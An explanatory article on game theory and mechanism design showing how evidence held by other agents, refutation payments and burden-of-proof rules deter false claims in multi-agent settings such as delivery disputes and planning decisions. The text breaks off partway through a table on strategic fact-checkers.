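# How checking by other agents deters false claims in multi-agent systems

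## What is a checkable claim, and who can check it?

In a multi-agent system, several decision-makers, such as people, firms or computer programs, each act on their own information and pursue their own goals. They rely on what others tell them, and an agent that would gain from misleading others has a reason to lie. Letting other agents check claims can deter such lies. If a rival can produce a document that a firm would claim does not exist, the firm may decide not to lie. Most of the theory comes from two parts of economics. Mechanism design studies how to write rules that lead self-interested agents to the outcome the rule-writer wants, and the study of disclosure games examines how agents choose what evidence to reveal.

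Suppose a courier tells a delivery platform that it left a parcel at the recipient's door. The courier is the *claimant*, the agent whose statement may be true or false. The platform did not see what happened, but it is the *judge*, the agent that acts on the claim, pays the courier's fee and can impose a fine. (Economists also call this role the planner, the principal or the court.) The recipient, a neighbour and the operator of a camera that points at the recipient's door are possible *verifiers*, agents that hold evidence about the claim or could get some.

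### States, cheap talk and hard evidence

A *state* is a full description of the facts that matter to the judge. In the courier example, three states are enough: the parcel is at the recipient's door, at the neighbour's door, or still in the van. The platform wants to pay only in the first case.

A common assumption is that the agents know the state and the judge does not. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2021), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, give the example of a government deciding whether to allow a building project. A development firm and an environmental organisation both know how serious the threat to nature is, but the firm always prefers to build and the organisation always prefers caution. Since neither side's preference depends on the threat, the government learns nothing about it from hearing what each side wants. The same is true of the courier, which wants the fee wherever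 the parcel is.

The courier's bare statement is *cheap talk*, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that such communication generally leads to good outcomes and the view that nobody should ever believe it. A speaker whose interests match the listener's has no reason to mislead. But a courier that wants the fee whether or not it has delivered would say "delivered" either way, so a sensible platform would ignore the statement.

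*Hard evidence* is something an agent can show only in some states, so that showing it rules the others out. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, illustrate it with a debt. A debtor who has paid can produce a receipt or a cancelled cheque, and a debtor who has not paid can produce neither. If the debtor's cheque bounced, the creditor can produce the bank's notice. Each side can also find a friend or colleague to testify, but that witness is available whatever happened, so the testimony proves nothing. The courier's case has the same structure:

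| What an agent can show | At the recipient's door | At the neighbour's door | Still in the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier: the statement "I delivered it" | yes | yes | yes |
| Courier: the parcel | no | no | yes |
| Recipient: the statement "nothing came" | yes | yes | yes |
| Recipient: the parcel | yes | no | no |
| Neighbour: the parcel | no | yes | no |
| Camera operator: a day's footage of an empty doorstep | no | yes | yes |

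Banerjee and colleagues write each piece of evidence as the set of states in which it exists. The footage is the set {neighbour's door, van}, and each bare statement is the set of all three states. A piece of evidence *refutes* any state that is not in its set. The footage therefore refutes "at the recipient's door", though it doesn't show where the parcel went. This notation guarantees that nobody can refute the truth, and that an agent that can prove something in one state can prove it in every other state where it is true.

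The recipient has the best reason to complain but, if nothing came, has no hard evidence. Producing the parcel would prove that the courier delivered it. Failing to produce it only weakly suggests non-delivery, because a recipient who received the parcel can hide it. Bull and Watson call showing a document positive evidence and failing to show it negative evidence. They prove that if a court can only move money between the two parties, it can pay a party more in state *a* than in state *b* only if that party has positive evidence of *a* or the other party has positive evidence of *b*. If the courier and the recipient are the only parties, and the parcel is either delivered or still in the van, the courier cannot prove delivery and the recipient cannot prove non-delivery. No contract of this kind can therefore reward the courier for delivering. The camera operator's footage solves this problem,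 provided that the operator shows it.

*Hard Evidence and Welfare in Adverse Selection Environments* (Pram, 2017) distinguishes evidence from information that the other side can see for itself. A cinema can see that a customer is a child, but it learns that a customer is a student only if the customer chooses to show a student card. Checking by other agents concerns facts like the customer's student status, which the judge learns only if somebody decides to reveal them.

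### Lies and honest errors

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a *lie* as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) describes a traditional definition that also requires the speaker to intend the listener to believe the statement. Under either definition, a courier that misread the house number and sincerely reported a delivery is mistaken but has not lied. A lie can also turn out to be true. In a Jean-Paul Sartre story that the encyclopedia retells, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there.

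Evidence can prove a claim false without showing whether the speaker lied or made a mistake. Footage of an empty doorstep, for example, doesn't show whether the courier knew the claim was false. The models mostly avoid this problem by assuming that agents know the state, so Banerjee and colleagues use "lie" for any inaccurate claim about it. Outside the models, a judge that fines every refuted claim also fines honest mistakes. Sobel makes a related point about law, that rules punishing lies would need to use an objective standard of truth instead of the speaker's beliefs.

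A claimant can also mislead without lying. In Sobel's model, a message names a set of states. The message is a lie if the true state is outside the set, true if it is inside, and the whole truth only if it is the only state in the set. If the parcel is at the neighbour's door, "the parcel has left the van" is true but not the whole truth. It is also harder to refute than "I left it at the recipient's door", because finding the parcel at the neighbour's door or checking the camera's footage would disprove only the more precise claim. How easily a claim can be checked therefore depends partly on how specific the judge requires it to be.

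### Nash equilibrium and mixed equilibrium

Whether a rule deters lying depends on what each agent expects the others to do. The usual tool for predicting this is the *Nash equilibrium*, a list of one strategy per agent in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, work through a game between a software vendor and a customer who has agreed to licence terms. The customer can comply or cheat, and the vendor, at some cost, can inspect or not. In each cell the vendor's payoff comes first:

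| | Customer complies | Customer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Vendor inspects | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

No cell is stable. If the vendor never inspects, the customer cheats. If the customer cheats, the vendor prefers to inspect, since −6 is better than −10. If the vendor inspects, the customer complies, but then the vendor would rather save the cost of inspecting, which gives the customer reason to cheat again.

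The game does have a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side chooses its actions with certain probabilities. A customer will mix only if cheating and complying have the same expected payoff. Complying gives 0. If the vendor inspects with probability 0.1, cheating gives 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90, which is also 0. The vendor will mix only if inspecting and not inspecting have the same expected payoff. This happens when the customer cheats with probability 0.2, and both options then give the vendor −2 on average. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, interprets such probabilities in two equivalent ways. Each individual may randomise, or fixed shares of a large population may each take one action every time, in which case one customer in five always cheats.

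Turocy and von Stengel point out that each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. A heavier penalty for cheating leaves the customer's rate of cheating at 0.2 and lowers the vendor's rate of inspection, because a smaller chance of a larger penalty is enough to keep the customer indifferent between cheating and complying. This result assumes that the vendor cannot commit to an inspection rate in advance. If it could credibly promise to inspect slightly more than one time in ten, the customer would do better to comply, and the vendor would lose only about 0.1 on average instead of 2.

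### Four activities that go by the name of verification

An agent may *show evidence it already holds*, as when the neighbour who has the parcel hands it over. Watson and Bull (2004), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, treat the decision to present evidence as inalienable, meaning that it belongs to the holder and the judge can only make presenting it more or less attractive. Sometimes the claimant's own evidence is enough. Dekel (2016), in *On Evidence in Games and Mechanism Design*, recalls a classic result about a seller who can prove anything true about the quality of a good. The seller with the best good proves it, which gives the seller with the next best a reason to do the same, and so on until buyers know the quality of every good. But if some sellers may have no evidence at all, those with poor goods can stay silent and be mistaken for sellers without evidence, and this is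 when evidence held by others matters most.

An agent may instead spend money or effort to *inspect*. The platform could send somebody to the doorstep, or the neighbour could walk over and look. Unlike showing a document the agent already has, inspecting requires money or effort before anyone knows what it will find. Lipman and co-authors combine the two in a model where an agent must search for evidence before it has anything to show.

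A judge may also *compare independent reports* without seeing any evidence. The platform asks the recipient and the neighbour separately where the parcel is, and fines both if their answers differ. Banerjee and colleagues note that heavy penalties for disagreement easily produce an equilibrium in which everyone tells the truth. They consider this too weak a goal because it requires only one good equilibrium. Two agents can also avoid the fine by telling the same lie.

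Finally, an agent may *dispute the claim before a judge*. The recipient files a complaint, the courier answers it, and the platform decides. Bull and Watson argue that a court acts on what the parties put in front of it, whereas economists often assume that it can see whatever the contract refers to. A dispute is therefore a procedure in which agents show evidence or look for it. It also includes cheap talk, which any agent could send whatever evidence it holds. In *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (2022), a message to a mechanism can contain both cheap talk and a part that depends on the agent's evidence.

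### Checking by peers and auditing by the judge

When the judge does the inspecting, it is called an audit, and the main difficulty is committing to carry it out. Dekel describes a principal with one good to give to one of several agents. All the agents want the good, and each privately knows how much the principal would gain by choosing them. The principal can pay to learn any agent's true value. The best rule names a favoured agent and a threshold. If all the others report values below the threshold, the favoured agent gets the good and the principal checks nobody. Otherwise the principal checks whoever reported the highest value and gives them the good if the report is correct. Agents report truthfully under this rule, so every check confirms what the principal already believed. A principal free to reconsider would therefore skip the check to save money, and agents who foresaw this would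 start to exaggerate.

When peers do the checking, they decide whether to check, and they have their own reasons for doing so. The neighbour knows about the misdelivered parcel without investigating, and a recipient who wants a refund will complain whether or not the platform has promised to investigate. But the judge has less control than it has over its own audits, because it cannot order a neighbour to reveal a parcel it does not know the neighbour has. The neighbour may prefer to keep the parcel, or the recipient may complain about one that arrived, so the judge has to consider the verifier's interests as well as the claimant's.

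### What deterrence requires

The prospect of checking can stop the courier from lying only if three conditions hold. The first is that someone must be able to refute the lie, which depends on who has the evidence. Banerjee and colleagues sort lies by whether other agents, only the liar, or nobody has the evidence against them. If the parcel is still in the van and there is no camera, only the courier could prove its own claim false.

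Someone who has the evidence must also want to use it. The camera operator can refute the courier's lie in both states where the courier would tell it, but gains nothing from the parcel and may not want to search a day's footage. The recipient cares a great deal but can offer only a statement.

To deter a false claim, the claimant's expected loss from being exposed must also exceed the expected gain from getting away with it. In Turocy and von Stengel's game, a player gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 90 if caught, so the expected gain from cheating falls to zero when the chance of detection reaches one in ten. This break-even probability is the *deterrence threshold*.

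## Which lies can other agents refute, and how can payments stop them?

Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, worked out how much a judge can achieve with whatever evidence the agents have. Banerjee and colleagues later reached a similar result with simpler rules, by sorting lies according to who can refute them. In both papers the judge asks all the agents about the state, so each agent both makes claims and checks the others' claims.

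### What an agent can prove

Ben-Porath and Lipman write a piece of evidence as the set of states in which an agent could show it, the same notation used earlier for the footage of the empty doorstep. Their example has one agent and two states, one in which the agent can play the piano and one in which it cannot. A pianist can prove the ability by playing a piece. Someone who cannot play can only make random noises, which prove nothing because a pianist could make them too. The agent can therefore prove that it can play but not that it can't. A fine for failing to play would not solve the problem, because it would punish both pianists who pretend they can't play and people who really can't.

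An agent can combine several pieces of evidence. If one document rules out state *a* and another rules out state *b*, showing both leaves only the states consistent with both documents. Banerjee and colleagues call the combination of everything an agent holds its *tightest evidence*. For their main result, they assume that an agent can always show its tightest evidence in a single message, a property economists call normality.

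### Sorting lies by who can refute them

In Banerjee and colleagues' example of the development firm and the environmental organisation, the government wants to allow the building project if the threat to nature is low, ask for a smaller version if the threat is medium, and scrap the project if the threat is high. The evidence consists of discoveries of environmental damage, which can rule out lower levels of threat but never higher ones:

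| True threat | What the firm can prove | What the organisation can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Low | nothing | nothing |
| Medium | the threat is medium or high | nothing |
| High | the threat is medium or high; the threat is high | the threat is high |

Suppose the true threat is medium, and both agents know it. If the organisation said "low", the firm could refute the claim by showing its discovery. That makes "low" an *other-refutable lie* for the organisation, meaning that at least one other agent has the evidence to refute it. If the firm said "low", only the firm would have evidence against the claim, so it would be a *self-refutable lie*. "High" is a *nonrefutable lie* for either agent, because nobody has evidence that rules it out.

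The class of a lie depends on the true state and on who tells it, as a full list for the example shows:

| True threat | False claim | If the firm makes it | If the organisation makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | medium or high | nonrefutable | nonrefutable |
| Medium | low | self-refutable | other-refutable |
| Medium | high | nonrefutable | nonrefutable |
| High | low or medium | other-refutable | other-refutable |

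When the threat is medium, the firm wants the government to believe "low" and the organisation wants it to believe "high". Neither can refute the other's preferred lie. The only lie another agent could refute is the organisation saying "low", which the organisation does not want to say. A judge that relied on the agents to expose each other would therefore miss both of the lies they want to tell.

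Banerjee and colleagues say that an agent *supports* a claim when it shows at least as much evidence as it would hold if the claim were true. They prove that at least one agent will always be unable to support a nonrefutable lie. For example, if the threat really were high, both the firm and the organisation could prove it, but neither can. If no agent can refute a lie, then each agent would still have all its current evidence if the lie were true. But some agent's evidence must differ between the true state and the one that the liar describes (otherwise the judge could not tell them apart), so that agent lacks some evidence that it would have if the lie were true.

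### When evidence can separate two states

The judge has a plan that assigns an outcome to each state. Ben-Porath and Lipman call the plan *measurable* if, whenever it assigns different outcomes to two states, at least one agent has different evidence in one state than in the other.

They show that no judge can carry out a plan that lacks this property if the agents' preferences are the same in every state. If every agent can show the same evidence and wants the same things in two states, the agents have the same options and payoffs in both, whatever rules the judge writes. The equilibria are therefore the same, so the judge cannot get different outcomes in the two states. For example, if the firm had no discovery to show when the threat is medium, the government would have to treat low and medium threats alike, however large its fines.

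Older theory, mainly due to Maskin and to Moore and Repullo, shows how a judge can learn the state from agents whose preferences change with it. This does not help in the cases Ben-Porath and Lipman consider, where preferences are the same in every state. In an injury trial, for example, the plaintiff wants higher damages and the defendant wants lower ones, however much harm was done.

It is more surprising that measurability is also sufficient, given that the judge can impose payments and that at least two agents know the state. The difference in evidence can be as small as one agent holding one proof in one state, and that agent may have every reason to hide it. Ben-Porath and Lipman show how this works in a game with two agents and two states, *A* and *B*. The claimant can prove *A* when *A* is true. The second agent never has any evidence, and nobody can ever prove *B*. Suppose the claimant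 always prefers the outcome that goes with *B*, so that it would like to keep its proof of *A* to itself. The judge sets these rules:

1. The claimant says "*A*" or "*B*".
2. The second agent accepts the claim or challenges it. If it accepts, the judge acts on the claim and nobody pays anything.
3. If the second agent challenges, the judge still acts on the original claim, but the claimant pays a fine *F* that is larger than anything it could gain by changing the outcome. It pays a small extra amount unless it shows proof of *A*. The challenger receives *F* if the presence or absence of proof contradicts the claim, and pays *F* otherwise.

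After a challenge, the claimant can no longer affect the outcome, so it loses nothing by showing its proof, and doing so saves it the small extra amount. It therefore shows proof of *A* exactly when *A* is true. Knowing this, the second agent challenges false claims and accepts true ones. The claimant would lose at least *F* by lying, so it tells the truth.

The second agent has no evidence of its own, but it knows the state and is willing to challenge. The judge needs it because, as Ben-Porath and Lipman point out, a lone agent in state *A* can do everything it would have done in state *B*. If it prefers the outcome for *B*, it will get that outcome in both states, even if the judge can impose unlimited fines. Their rules also work when proofs can be forged, as long as faking a proof of *A* costs more than the small extra amount, because a claimant then has no reason to fake it.

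These rules require agents to predict what others will do at later stages. Ben-Porath and Lipman also have a single-round version for three or more agents, but it relies on an integer game. When the reports conflict in certain ways, the agent that named the largest number gets its way, so every agent would want to have named a larger one, and no equilibrium can include such a conflict. Critics have long considered this device artificial, and Banerjee and colleagues do without it. They prove that with two or more agents, a judge can write single-round rules under which every Nash equilibrium, including every mixed one, leads to the planned outcome if and only if the plan is measurable. Each agent names a state and shows one piece of evidence, which may combine all the evidence the agent has.

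### Four payments

Banerjee and colleagues choose the unit of money so that no agent would pay more than 1 to change the outcome. The judge picks the outcome that fits the first agent's claim and imposes four payments. With two agents they are as follows:

| Payment | When it applies | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation | One agent's evidence refutes the other's claim, and the reverse is not true | The agent whose claim is false pays the refuter 5 |
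| Lack of support | Either agent shows less evidence than it would hold if the claim were true | The claimant pays 2 |
| Disagreement | The two agents' claims imply different tightest evidence for the agent in question | That agent pays 1 |
| Withholding | Any claim lacks support from any agent | Each agent pays the share of all states that its own evidence leaves open |

The example has three states. If the withholding payment applies, a firm that shows its discovery leaves two of them possible and pays 2/3, while a firm that shows nothing pays 1. When both agents tell the truth and show everything, nobody pays.

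The refutation payment of 5 is large enough to cover everything an agent might lose by switching from an other-refutable lie to the truth: up to 1 from the change of outcome, 2 for lack of support, 1 for disagreement and nearly 1 for withholding. The payment of 2 for lack of support is in turn large enough to cover the change of outcome and the disagreement. With *I* agents, the refutation payment is 2*I* + 1 and the payment for lack of support is *I*, while the payment for disagreement stays at 1 for each agent with whom an agent disagrees.

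The payments first rule out other-refutable lies. Suppose the threat is medium, but the firm and the organisation both say "low" and show nothing. A simple fine for disagreement would not deter this shared lie. Under the four payments, neither agent owes anything yet, since their claims agree and a low threat would leave both without evidence. But the firm can keep its own claim, show its discovery and collect 5 from the organisation. The organisation can anticipate this, so it does better to say "medium". In general, showing evidence is free, so an agent that can refute another's claim gains from doing so however rarely the other lies, and the liar must expect to lose 5 every time.

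Now suppose the organisation tells a nonrefutable lie by saying "high", hoping that the government will scrap the project. Neither agent can show the proof that would exist if this were true, so the organisation pays 2 for lack of support. The withholding payment now applies too, which gives the firm a reason to show its discovery. Once the firm does so, "medium" has full support, and the organisation can avoid the payment of 2 by switching to that claim. It then pays at most 1 for disagreement and loses less than 1 from the change of outcome, so it is better off switching.

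That leaves the self-refutable lie, the firm's claim that the threat is low. The organisation now says "medium" and has nothing to show. Working through the rules gives the amounts that each side would pay:

| Firm's claim | Firm's discovery | Firm pays | Organisation pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | hides it | 2 | 3 |
| Low | shows it | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | hides it | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | shows it | 0 | 0 |

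A firm that says "low" is better off showing its discovery, because hiding it leaves the organisation's truthful claim without support and triggers the withholding payment. But the firm would hold that discovery if the threat were medium, not if it were low. The firm's claim and the organisation's claim therefore imply different evidence for the firm, and the firm pays 1. The larger project is worth less than 1 to the firm, so it tells the truth.

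The table also shows why punishing lies is not enough. A firm that is hiding its discovery pays 2 if it says "low" and 3 if it switches to "medium", since its true claim would then lack support too. Being honest about the threat lowers its payment only once the evidence is disclosed. Banerjee and colleagues stress that a liar must always have a profitable way to return to the truth. Otherwise, the agents could be stuck in an equilibrium in which they lie and pay for it, and the judge would get the wrong outcome. Their rules therefore put disclosing evidence first.

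This explains why the judge does not fine a firm that says "low" but shows a discovery that contradicts it. Such a fine would give a lying firm a reason to hide its discovery, and the remaining checks work only if they start from complete evidence.

Under the four payments, showing more evidence never leaves an agent worse off, whatever the other agents do, so an agent can see that it should show all it has without predicting their behaviour. Once every agent does so, each kind of lie in turn does worse than the truth. Banerjee and colleagues use this to show that the rules also work for agents that only discard, step by step, any strategy that never does better than another and sometimes does worse.

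### Agents that know the state

Both papers assume that every agent knows the state and knows that the others know it. They assume much less knowledge about preferences. Ben-Porath and Lipman show that the judge needs to know only an upper limit on what a change of outcome is worth to the agents, and that the agents need to know no more than this about each other's preferences.

The assumption that agents know the state is harder to drop, because the rules make mistakes expensive. Suppose the organisation sincerely but wrongly believes that the threat is high, and says so. It pays 2 for lack of support, 1 for disagreement and 1 for withholding, or 4 in total. The firm, which has told the truth and shown everything, also pays 1 for disagreement and 2/3 for withholding. No one owes these payments if no agent ever makes a mistake, but if agents sometimes do, a truthful agent would regularly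 lose out because of other agents' errors.

Agents may also know the state without knowing what evidence the others have managed to find, the situation that *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* examines.

### Evidence that does not fit in one message

Normality fails when agents lack the time or space to present all their evidence. Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Implementation with Evidence*, give the example of experts who know which of two propositions are true but can each prove only one of them. Suppose first that only one expert has any proofs. If both propositions are true, the expert can prove either one, but it could have given the same proof if only that proposition were true. A judge who hears all the evidence in a single round therefore cannot have three different outcomes for "both", "only the first" and "only the second".

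Kartik and Tercieux draw this conclusion for groups of three or more experts, but it seems too pessimistic for groups of that size. The judge can ask one expert to prove the first proposition and another to prove the second, and both proofs can exist only if both propositions are true. Having more experts can therefore make up for a limit on what each can prove.

A procedure with several stages can also help. Ben-Porath and Lipman's result for challenges does not require normality, even if each agent may present evidence only once. If a lone expert claims that both propositions are true when only the first is, a rival who knows this can challenge the second, which the expert then has to prove but cannot.

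### Fines that are large enough

In equilibrium nobody pays, but the threat of payment has to be credible, and an agent may not have 5 times the value of the decision. With two agents, some large threatened payments are unavoidable. In an example from Ben-Porath and Lipman, two agents want opposite outcomes, and each values its preferred outcome at 1. If every payment must stay below 1/2, no rules can carry out the judge's plan.

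With three or more agents, the payments can be as small as the judge likes if it can also choose the outcome by lottery. Banerjee and colleagues divide the decision into many rounds, each with a small chance of determining the outcome. The agents first report the state under a scaled-down version of the four payments, which is enough to get the truth because so little depends on this first report. In every later round they report again, and the judge fines the first agent to depart from the original unanimous report. If there are 100 rounds, lying in one of them is worth at most 0.01, so a fine slightly above 0.01 deters it. Fining only the first departure is enough because no agent wants to be the first to depart.

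People may also react badly to large fines. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested Moore and Repullo's procedure, which Ben-Porath and Lipman adapted for their challenge game, in the laboratory. The original procedure uses no hard evidence, and a challenged claimant reveals the truth by choosing between two options. Participants lied in a substantial number of cases even when buyer and seller both knew exactly what the good was worth. Many of the liars doubted that their trading partner would act rationally. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) studied related procedures and found that large fines led people to retaliate against challengers who were in the right. Single-round rules leave no later stage for retaliation, though agents that meet again could retaliate in later dealings.

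Finally, two agents may agree to cancel the fines. If both owe money to the judge, both gain by settling privately and sharing what they save. In a contract between two parties, each fine therefore has to go to the other party. Banerjee and colleagues show that such a contract can work, whatever the parties' preferences, only if every pair of states A and B with different outcomes meets one of two conditions. Either a single agent can refute A when B is true and B when A is true, or both agents can refute one of the states when the other state is true and neither agent can do the reverse.

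The firm and the organisation pass for medium and high threats. Both can refute "medium" when the threat is high, but neither can refute "high" when it is medium. They fail for low and medium threats, where only the firm has evidence and only in one direction. A buyer and a seller do better if the buyer has a private test that can prove whether the seller made a promised investment. A buyer who falsely denied the investment would need a failed test result, which would not exist. With three or more agents, these tests are unnecessary for balancing the payments, because the judge can pass each fine on to other agents without distorting their incentives.

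### Evidence that costs something to show

When showing evidence is free, an agent will refute a lie however unlikely the lie is. If showing it has a cost, the agent will do so only if the expected reward is large enough. Banerjee and colleagues prove that measurability is still sufficient if the judge knows an upper limit on the cost, but the payments have to be larger. In a case with two agents and three states, where showing evidence costs up to 1, one solution sets the refutation payment above 10 instead of 5, and the withholding payment at more than six times the share of states left open.

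In the proof, a large reward for refuting cannot eliminate other-refutable lies at once, but it keeps them rare. Most claims then need the other agents' full evidence for support, so the larger withholding payment leads every agent to show all its evidence. Once all the evidence is always shown, even a rare other-refutable lie is certain to be refuted, so these lies disappear altogether. However, truthful agents bear the cost of showing their evidence every time. The upper limit also covers only evidence that an agent already holds, not the cost of searching for it.

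Kartik and Tercieux take a stricter view and ask what a judge can achieve if agents must show only their lowest-cost evidence in equilibrium. In their model, the cost of showing something may vary with the state. Hard evidence is the special case in which the cost is either zero or prohibitive.

Kartik and Tercieux's condition, *evidence-monotonicity*, generalises an older one by Maskin. Suppose the agents behave as they would in state *s*, but the true state is *t*, which calls for a different outcome. The condition requires some agent to prefer, in *t*, an alternative combination of outcome and evidence that it would not have preferred in *s*. Otherwise, the behaviour that was an equilibrium in *s* is also an equilibrium in *t*, and the judge gets the wrong outcome. They prove that no plan can work unless the condition holds. With three or more agents, it is also sufficient, as long as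 there are always at least two who would prefer a different outcome to the chosen one.

Every plan satisfies evidence-monotonicity if, in each state, at least one agent even slightly dislikes lying about the state. That agent's statements are then no longer cheap talk. If the agents all report *s* when the truth is *t*, this agent would rather say *t*, provided that doing so leaves the outcome unchanged. The result covers even plans that are not measurable because every agent could say the same things in every state, even if it dislikes saying the false ones.

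A signal doesn't help refute a false claim if it costs more to send when the claim is false than when it is true. Kartik and Tercieux consider an employer who wants to give a job to the ablest worker and pay a wage equal to that worker's productivity. Workers can signal their ability by acquiring education, which is useless in itself but cheaper for abler people. Suppose the workers all act as if they were abler than they are. Exposing them would require a signal that is cheaper for less able workers, but any amount of education costs those workers more. The employer's plan therefore fails. It might succeed if the employer let workers spend money on education in equilibrium, but Kartik and Tercieux rule this out as wasteful.

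Kartik and Tercieux also show that, when the agents' preferences do not change with the state, a judge can use hard evidence only if it can reward the agents who present it. An agent will not refute a false claim that leads to its favourite outcome unless it gets something in return. When the threat is medium, only the firm can refute "low", but it will not do so without a reward because that claim gets its project approved in full.

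## Whose interests should a verifier have?

Many judges cannot fine liars or reward the people who expose them. A voter or a shopper, for example, can only decide what to believe and act on it. Without such payments, an agent that already holds evidence will show it only if it wants the judge to believe what the evidence proves. A verifier's own interests must therefore give it a reason to refute false claims.

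### Reading silence as bad news

Sometimes the judge needs no verifier. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a sale in which the seller knows several facts about a product and earns a commission that rises with the quantity sold. The seller may hide facts or make vague statements, such as "meets or exceeds the standard", but cannot make false ones, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws.

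The result is the chain of disclosures described earlier, which economists call *unravelling*. Suppose quality is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. If no seller disclosed anything, buyers would expect a 2, so a seller with a 3 would prove it. The remaining silent sellers would average 1.5, so a seller with a 2 would prove that too, and buyers would infer that any seller who stayed silent had a 1. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument.

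Milgrom's proof is shorter. Any seller could disclose everything, so no seller will accept an estimate below the quality that its facts imply. Buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so they can't overestimate some sellers without underestimating others. Since they underestimate no seller, every estimate must be exactly right.

Sellers of poor goods can stay silent if buyers cannot tell who has evidence. In the model by Dye (1985) that Dekel describes, if quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and half of all sellers have no evidence, sellers with evidence show it only if their quality is above about 41. Buyers correctly expect silent sellers to average about 41, so they overestimate a seller who is hiding proof of a quality of 10.

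The cost of showing evidence has a similar effect. If every seller has evidence but showing it costs as much as 10 points of quality are worth, sellers with quality below 20 stay silent. Milgrom also shows that if buyers have time to take in only a few facts, there is an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable ones and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

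Unravelling also requires honest claimants to have proof. A courier that did leave the parcel at the door has no proof of it, so a platform that treated missing proof as evidence of a false claim would never pay. In such cases the judge needs evidence from someone else.

### When rivals bring out the truth

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. If the judge is shrewd, knows which facts matter and knows what the parties want, a single party may be enough, because the judge can draw inferences from what it leaves out. If the judge is naive or poorly informed, even several competing parties will not generally bring out all the relevant information.

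Competition can make up for a judge's naivety if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica require that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the judge to know it. That party will prove it, and the judge only has to look at the proof. Competing for the same customers does not guarantee this. If every heater of a certain type is a fire risk, rival manufacturers all gain from keeping quiet about it. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition also helps a judge who tries to serve the parties' own welfare, since a wrong decision then hurts at least one of them.

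### One opponent and one document

This reasoning relies on a party that can prove the true state outright. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) found that much weaker evidence is enough when the speakers' preferences conflict. *Language and Economics* (Lipman, 2002) illustrates the result with a thousand states, but three are enough to see how it works.

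Suppose a driver has damaged a cyclist's bicycle, and the loss is £100, £200 or £300. Both of them know the amount, but the judge does not. The cyclist wants a high award and has no evidence. The driver wants a low award and has, for each false amount, a document that disproves only that amount. The judge has time to read one document.

If the judge hears only from the driver, the judge will not always learn what the driver owes. A driver who owes 1 could show the document that rules out 3, but a driver who owes 2 has that document too. The document that rules out 2 is no better, because a driver who owes 3 could also show it.

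Now suppose the cyclist first names an amount. The judge awards that amount unless the driver disproves it, in which case the judge awards 1. The awards are as follows:

| True loss | Cyclist says 1 | Cyclist says 2 | Cyclist says 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (driver disproves 2) | 1 (driver disproves 3) |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 (driver disproves 3) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 (driver disproves 2) | 3 |

A cyclist who has lost 2 or 3 does best by telling the truth. One who has lost 1 gets 1 whatever they say. The judge still awards the right amount, but the cyclist has no reason to be honest unless being caught in a lie brings a small extra penalty.

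The cyclist's unsupported statement helps because the driver then knows which document to bring. In Lipman's version with a thousand states, one unsupported claim followed by one piece of evidence from the opponent reveals the state exactly. Without the claim, two pieces of evidence from the opponent can leave the judge with 998 possibilities, and even 500 would be less useful than the claim and one piece of evidence.

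The result depends on the driver's interests. Suppose the verifier is instead a repair shop that holds the same documents but can charge more if the award is larger. When the loss is 1 and the cyclist claims 3, the shop withholds the documents, and a judge who believes any claim that nobody disproves awards 3. A parts supplier with copies of the documents would also gain from the larger repair, so adding it as another verifier changes nothing.

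A shrewd judge could respond by awarding the lowest amount that nobody has disproved. The shop would then disprove as many low amounts as it could, and the award would again be correct. But the judge would have to read two documents to establish a loss of 3, and up to 999 if there were a thousand possible losses, whereas one document is always enough when the shop has an opponent.

Lipman and Seppi's general rule is to believe a claim unless someone refutes it. Speakers take turns naming a state and showing evidence. When a speaker refutes the current claim, the judge provisionally accepts that speaker's claim instead. The judge acts on the claim that is left at the end. The judge does not need to know what each speaker wants. It is enough that, for any two conclusions the judge compares, each has a speaker who prefers it to the other. Lipman's simplified version also assumes that all speakers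 have access to the same evidence.

The rule includes a burden of proof because some false claims cannot be refuted, such as "the threat is high" when the threat from the building project was only medium. Anyone who claims a high threat must show evidence that would not exist if the threat were lower. No false conclusion can last as long as any evidence that can establish the truth can also be used to overturn a false claim. Some speaker prefers the truth to the false conclusion, and on their turn they can refute the current claim and prove their own, which nobody can then refute.

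### A fact-checker with interests of its own

The verifiers so far already had their evidence. In *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking* (Levkun, 2022), the verifier is a fact-checker that pays a cost *c* for each check. A claimant wants a judge to approve a proposal, and only the claimant knows whether the proposal is good or bad for the judge. Before the claimant speaks, the fact-checker commits to how often it will check each possible claim. A check fails with probability *p* and otherwise shows whether the claim is true. Nobody can fine the claimant.

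The judge gains 1 − *ω* from approving a good proposal, loses *ω* from approving a bad one, and gets 0 from rejecting either. The judge therefore approves only if the probability that the proposal is good exceeds *ω*. Levkun compares three kinds of fact-checker: one that wants what is best for the judge, an ally of the claimant that always wants approval, and an opponent that always wants rejection.

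Each of them checks either all the time or never, depending on whether the cost is below a certain limit. Levkun's formulas give these limits when *ω* is 0.5 and one check in five fails, with a 75% chance of a good proposal in the last column:

| Fact-checker | Judge would otherwise reject | Judge would otherwise approve |
|---|---|---|
| On the judge's side | 0.2 | 0.1 |
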